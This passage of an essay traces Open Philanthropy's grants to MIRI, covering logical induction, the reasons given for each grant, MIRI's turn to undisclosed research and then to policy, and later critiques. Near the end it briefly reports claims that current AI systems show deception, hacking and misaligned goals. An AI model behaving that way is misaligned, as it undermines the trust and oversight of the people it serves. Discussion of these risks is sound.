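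### Logical induction

MIRI had meanwhile published *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the result it had kept confidential during the 2016 review. The paper treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 30 cents, the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 30% and must buy or sell shares at that price. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements.

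A trader is a strategy that buys and sells each day in response to the prices. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day 100, the trader has spent $50, which is the most it ever risked. Each share is now worth $1, so the trader is $50 ahead on day 100 and $500 ahead on day 1,000.

This trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the list of proved statements. A trader exploits the market if these values have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

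The digits of pi show how this rule produces sensible probabilities. Suppose a tenth of the digits are 7s and no efficient method can predict distant digits. If the market kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader could sell these shares and pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average gain of 5 cents each. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could make the same profit by buying. (A trader has to limit its unsettled bets to keep its possible losses bounded.) The price must therefore approach 10 cents. If there were an efficient way to predict the digits, a trader could use it to make money until the prices reflected it.

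Traders also keep the prices logically consistent. If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of receiving $1, without knowing what the statement means. A single criterion thus provides both abilities that MIRI had struggled to combine in its earlier papers. Garrabrant and colleagues discussed 17 features that others had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their method so that a computer could carry it out and no efficient trader could exploit it, then proved that ten more of the features followed from these two.

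Their program combines the traders into one large trader, with a limited budget for each, and then finds prices at which the large trader makes almost no profit. This is difficult because the trades themselves depend on the prices. One example is a statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy; otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by requiring traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees a price very near 50 cents where buying and selling balance. A logical inductor can therefore have reasonable beliefs about its own beliefs, which was the aim of MIRI's work on reflective reasoning.

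The method is not meant for practical use, and Garrabrant and colleagues called its running time "abysmal". No program can even compute in general how long the prices will take to become reliable. Such a program would give, for each statement and each price below $1, a date after which the statement would stay above that price if it had a proof. The price of a statement without a proof never approaches $1, so checking its price against these dates would eventually show that it had no proof. The program could therefore be used to determine whether any given statement had a proof, which no program can do for all of arithmetic.

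The price in the pi example is therefore guaranteed to approach 10 cents eventually, but not to be close on any particular day. An advisor had made a similar complaint about *Inductive Coherence* in 2016. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way a logical inductor revises its beliefs is also "not very transparent", which is a notable weakness in research meant to help people understand how AI systems reason. But they hoped the method would be useful as an ideal. Solomonoff's theory of prediction cannot run on a computer, yet its basic approach of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning.

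### The October 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, again as general support. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* explained that the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere, because Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding. The annual amount was two and a half times the 2016 grant, but still within the limit of $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered defensible in 2016.

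Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that there was a "strong chance" of renewal, but it described the larger grant as coming sooner than expected. The main new reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. This person was interested in AI safety, and both the machine learning community generally and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these three criteria comparably well and was as excited about MIRI's technical research. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

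Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, given the balance of its technical advisors' opinions. But it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety. A funder can expect a project to fail and still support it if success would be valuable enough, and Dewey had used similar reasoning to justify some funding at 10%.

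### How much can one review support?

The review partly filled the gap Dewey had described, because a leading AI researcher had now examined some HRAD work and admired it. It also covered the result MIRI considered its best, which no external reviewer had assessed in 2016. The review is therefore good evidence that MIRI could produce excellent technical research.

The review is weaker evidence that the research would make AI safer. The reviewer's interest in safety makes their enthusiasm more relevant, but Open Philanthropy reported no argument from them about how logical induction would apply to real systems, which was Dewey's main doubt. On a simple reading of his figures, the lack of advocates had lowered his credence only from about 25% to 20%, so an enthusiastic expert would not have changed it much.

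The strength of the evidence also depends on how many experts Open Philanthropy consulted. Suppose an outstanding result has a 60% chance of impressing a leading researcher and an ordinary result has a 10% chance. Someone who gives logical induction a 10% chance of being outstanding should raise this to 40% after one researcher praises it. But if Open Philanthropy had asked five researchers and only one was impressed, the same person should lower it to about 3%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many leading researchers it had asked about logical induction. Its explanation also did not include the review, so readers cannot check the praise against the paper, as they can with the 2016 criticisms.

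Open Philanthropy said that it would not generally make a comparable grant to a lab on the basis of such a review alone. It added the review to its original case for MIRI, which rested on MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, shared values, distinctive perspective and past work. It had also become less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, which removed one of its reasons for keeping the first grant small. Together, these reasons reasonably support a move towards the top of the 2016 range, but not a claim that MIRI's agenda was correct.

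The 2017 grant also settled a public bet. After the first grant, Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI's research record, bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not evaluate MIRI's research more favourably. Lewis conceded after the 2017 announcement and said the outcome suggested that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. The money was to go to a charity of the winner's choice, and Shulman chose MIRI. Shulman could win while Open Philanthropy remained sceptical, because he only needed its opinion to improve. *Bet Payoff 1* records that Lewis lost a separate bet over the same announcement. He had bet that Open Philanthropy would report neither more confidence in MIRI's impact nor a larger grant within two years, and he lost after four months.

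## What happened to the funding and the assessment as MIRI changed its work?

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI two more general-support grants, in 2019 and 2020. They totaled more than twice as much as the first two combined, and Open Philanthropy gave much less explanation for them.

### The 2019 and 2020 grants

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant, on top of the $1.25 million a year from the 2017 grant. It added money in November 2019, bringing the new grant to $2,652,500. MIRI planned to spend it on alignment research, a summer fellows programme, internships and workshops for computer scientists. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy's page on the grant, contains no new assessment of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy wrote there that the "basic pros and cons" looked much the same as before and that it had set the amount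 by combining a committee's judgements.

This was the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a small group of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisors who knew the organisations concerned. Members read material from several grantees and discussed how much more money each could use. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees, or saved part of it for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. One enthusiastic member could therefore raise a grant considerably. If three members wanted to give an organisation $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, it would get $3 million, although two of them thought that was too much. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that it chose averages over consensus to leave room for individual judgement.

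Open Philanthropy had found it hard to decide how much to give these grantees, and even harder to understand them well enough to hold them accountable. It admitted that it was not vetting them as thoroughly as it would have liked, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it investigated. A donor who took the later grants to mean that experts had come to approve of MIRI's research would have made this mistake.

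The 2020 grant was for $7,703,750, MIRI's largest up to then. Open Philanthropy gave almost the same explanation as in 2019 and did not say how long the grant would last, but MIRI (2020) announced that it covered two years. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750 of the total. The remaining $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with Delo, and other funders paid his share.

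| Grant | Amount | Term | Yearly rate | Who set the amount | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50 million | Open Philanthropy staff | MIRI's past work, and doubt about the low assessment of its research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million | Open Philanthropy staff | A leading researcher's praise for logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million | Committee | Pros and cons much as before |
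| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million | Committee | Pros and cons much as before |

The four grants total about $14.6 million, and 71% of that came from the two that Open Philanthropy explained least. Its yearly rate of funding in 2020 was more than two and a half times the $1.5 million it had considered the most it could defend in 2016. However, MIRI's annual budget had also grown, from about $2 million to about $7 million.

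MIRI expected the new grant and the rest of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs. Without Delo's share, the grants would cover about 50% of MIRI's budget, so Open Philanthropy may still have been following that practice with its main funders' money.

### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

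In 2017, MIRI started a new line of research alongside Agent Foundations. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described it as an attempt to answer the same basic questions by writing software. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts a network in many small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI hoped for a method that was just as widely applicable but produced systems whose workings people could understand. It also hoped to use more engineers, because its older work had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

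It is less clear what happened to the 2016 machine learning agenda, which MIRI had expected to take up about half of its research time. Jessica Taylor, the recruit Open Philanthropy had noted for her practical experience with machine learning, left in 2017. A year later, Soares compared the new research only with Agent Foundations and wrote that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. By then, the agenda probably no longer made up half of MIRI's work.

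Soares also announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep most results internal unless they specifically decided to release them. One reason was the risk that a better understanding of AI would help people build more powerful systems before anyone could make them safe. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would have been happy to publish something like it. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which of the two a new idea would resemble.

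Soares also had practical reasons. Researchers reported that they thought more freely in private, and writing for outsiders took time. He did not think other people would get much from half-finished ideas.

He expected the policy to make fundraising harder, because donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved support. For example, he reported that he had solved the original version of an Agent Foundations problem about agents that build successors like themselves. He said a paper would appear soon, "or, at least, eventually", but until it did, outsiders could not check the result. Open Philanthropy's committee may have learned more from the material MIRI submitted, but nobody could repeat the 2016 review on research that MIRI did not release.

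Soares added that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. If so, most of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors had little reason to change their minds. He also wrote that MIRI was no longer trying to build the field or influence other researchers, although Open Philanthropy had funded it in 2016 partly because it brought people into AI safety. MIRI continued some of this work, since the 2019 grant helped pay for its fellowships and workshops.

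### The new research disappoints

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the new research but disappointment with its concrete results. Open Philanthropy awarded its largest grant to MIRI two months later. By the end of 2020 Soares had concluded that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes him as unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a mistake in the theory. He also thought progress had been too slow, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

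This failure is not direct evidence about the papers reviewers read in 2016. Agent Foundations had continued separately and in public. Scott Garrabrant had developed a new way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy, whose unfinished draft had divided the 2016 readers, worked with Alex Appel on how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. They also published a paper in the *Journal of Applied Logics* on estimates a computer can make in a reasonable time.

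But the failure is relevant to whether MIRI could have used a much larger grant well in 2016, because its most ambitious project did not succeed when MIRI had the money to hire engineers and spend more than $7 million a year. A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, defended another large research push, in 2020 and 2021, as "absolutely the right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing. A gamble with a small chance of a very large benefit can be right even if it fails, and Open Philanthropy had justified supporting MIRI in 2017 as a gamble of this kind. The failure of such a gamble is weak evidence about whether it was reasonable, so a funder has to judge it by the arguments made beforehand.

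### From research to public warning

After about 2022, MIRI turned from technical research to warning the public and policymakers about AI. In 2024 it argued that governments should shut down development of the most advanced AI and build an "off-switch", the ability to halt such work.

MIRI's Agent Foundations researchers, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, given how quickly AI was advancing. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it raise its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to separate from it. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team (abramdemski, 2024). He said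 he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet found funding, and that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller arguing for an international halt to developing superhuman AI. MIRI spent about $7.1 million that year, close to its 2020 level, but mainly on communications and on a governance team that works out how governments could enforce such a halt. That team drafted an international agreement. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported six new papers from the governance team, and MIRI was still publishing mainly on policy in October 2026.

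### Did Open Philanthropy reassess MIRI?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. It reported no results from any such reassessment with its 2019 or 2020 grant. Its explanations of those two grants refer back to its earlier explanations, so its view of MIRI's strengths and weaknesses had apparently changed little since 2017.

Open Philanthropy also said little about the conditions it had suggested in 2016 for a renewal at that point. It offered no stronger case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, and MIRI's new secrecy made its other research harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy did not mention any impressive results from the machine learning agenda. The closest to such a result in MIRI's public work in 2020 was probably Evan Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals for building safe AI with existing methods.

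MIRI more plausibly met the remaining condition, a new benefit of another kind. It ran workshops for computer scientists, and Open Philanthropy gave it a separate $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work. But Open Philanthropy did not cite these activities as a reason for renewing its support. Its published reasons do not show that MIRI met any of the conditions or explain why the yearly rate of funding almost tripled between the 2019 and 2020 grants. The committee may have rated MIRI more highly, or it may have had more money to divide.

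It is uncertain whether Open Philanthropy has given MIRI general support since 2020. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* shows that a $50,000 grant made through MIRI in November 2020 was for AI Impacts. In 2025, the related awards on Open Philanthropy's page for the 2019 grant included no general support after the 2020 grant, but that short list also omitted the 2016 grant. At the end of 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and said generous support in 2020 and 2021 had made an earlier one unnecessary. It did not know how many of its past funders would pay for its new work. None of this shows whether Open Philanthropy decided to stop its general support, or why.

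### The early judgements and the AI of 2026

Open Philanthropy's advisors thought HRAD was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so this is so far the scenario in which the advisors expected MIRI's research to help least.

MIRI's leaders eventually lost confidence in that research too, but for a different reason. The advisors had doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety, while Soares and Yudkowsky concluded that nobody was likely to solve enough of them in time. The two views had similar practical consequences for a funder in 2016, since theory that arrives too late cannot make AI safer. But the rapid progress of deep learning supports only the argument about time, and does not show that people can align very powerful systems without the understanding MIRI wanted.

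Dewey's preferred alternative, training AI to reason in ways that people approve of, has had more influence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Two of Open Philanthropy's advisors, Christiano and Amodei, helped develop the method at OpenAI. Researchers first used it to teach simple behaviours in toy environments. They later applied it to language models, and it became a standard part of training them.

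This was a good prediction about which kind of research would be useful in practice, though the advisors helped make it come true. Its success supports Dewey's safety argument less strongly. He had imagined systems that reached decisions through steps people endorsed, but people who compare finished answers may not know how the system arrived at them. *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective by former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, argues that the engineering soon lost its connection to Christiano's theory. In that theory, many copies of a system that safely imitates people would work together on problems too hard for one of them. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that this leaves the hardest part unsolved, because the danger could lie in how the copies interact.

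MIRI's defenders can answer that nobody has yet shown how to reliably align much more capable systems. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, the MIRI employee who had defended the failed research push contrasted AI with nuclear physics, where experts largely agree about what will happen inside a reactor. AI experts disagree widely about whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, which the employee took as a sign that nobody understands the technology well enough. This disagreement is a good reason not to assume that the problem is solved, though it does not show that MIRI is right.

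The employee also argued that present systems confirm some of MIRI's old warnings, such as those about deception, hacking and goals that only roughly match what people want. But Dewey had expected some failures to appear in weaker systems, where researchers could notice and study them, so the problems fit both views so far. The disagreement is about whether fixes that work on these systems will still work on much stronger ones.

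None of this tests Dewey's estimate of a 10% chance that HRAD would significantly help, because he had assumed that the research would reach maturity, and it has not. METR's findings show a need for better methods, but not that MIRI's methods would have met it.

### Should Open Philanthropy have given more?

Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, thinks Open Philanthropy made a serious mistake. He argues that MIRI's early warnings showed an unusually deep understanding of AI risk, and that a funder willing to take chances should have supported MIRI generously. Instead, he says, Karnofsky gave most to prestigious institutions. In 2017 MIRI got $3.75 million, while OpenAI got $30 million and university groups almost $10 million. Ngo also accuses Dewey of deferring to AI researchers who did not yet take the risk seriously.

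The accusation against Dewey is only partly fair, because he gave most weight to Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, who had worked on AI safety themselves. Foreseeing a danger is also limited evidence that someone can prevent it. Ngo himself credits Christiano with predicting better than Yudkowsky how gradually AI would advance, and with being right that researchers could come close to human-level AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. In retrospect, these successes make Open Philanthropy's decision to listen to Christiano more reasonable.

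Wei Dai, who did early work on decision theory, questioned what a larger grant would have achieved. He believed that MIRI still planned in 2016 to build a safe superhuman AI itself with a small team, which he considered a grave strategic error. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai cited a plan from about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and what a former MIRI researcher had told him. Ngo answered that the plan would at least have failed harmlessly, because its first step was to solve the theoretical problems.

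A better argument for MIRI is that the research Open Philanthropy preferred may have sped up AI development. According to Ngo, work on human feedback made language models much easier to use and contributed to ChatGPT, which then drew many billions of dollars of investment into AI. Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this because OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model trained with feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. That result doesn't show how much sooner the investment came because of feedback. If Ngo is right, the 2016 comparison between MIRI's work and other safety research left out a real disadvantage of the other research. MIRI had restricted its own publications in 2018 to avoid this kind of effect.

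Ngo also thinks that people framed the choice too narrowly. In his view, both MIRI and Christiano treated a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build safe AI from scratch. He hopes researchers can use such a theory to align neural networks built without it. This would answer the advisors' objection about deep learning if it worked, but it is still unproven. In 2017, Dewey had asked for a demonstration that HRAD could help explain how an existing system might fail, and the same demonstration would be the best support for Ngo's proposal.
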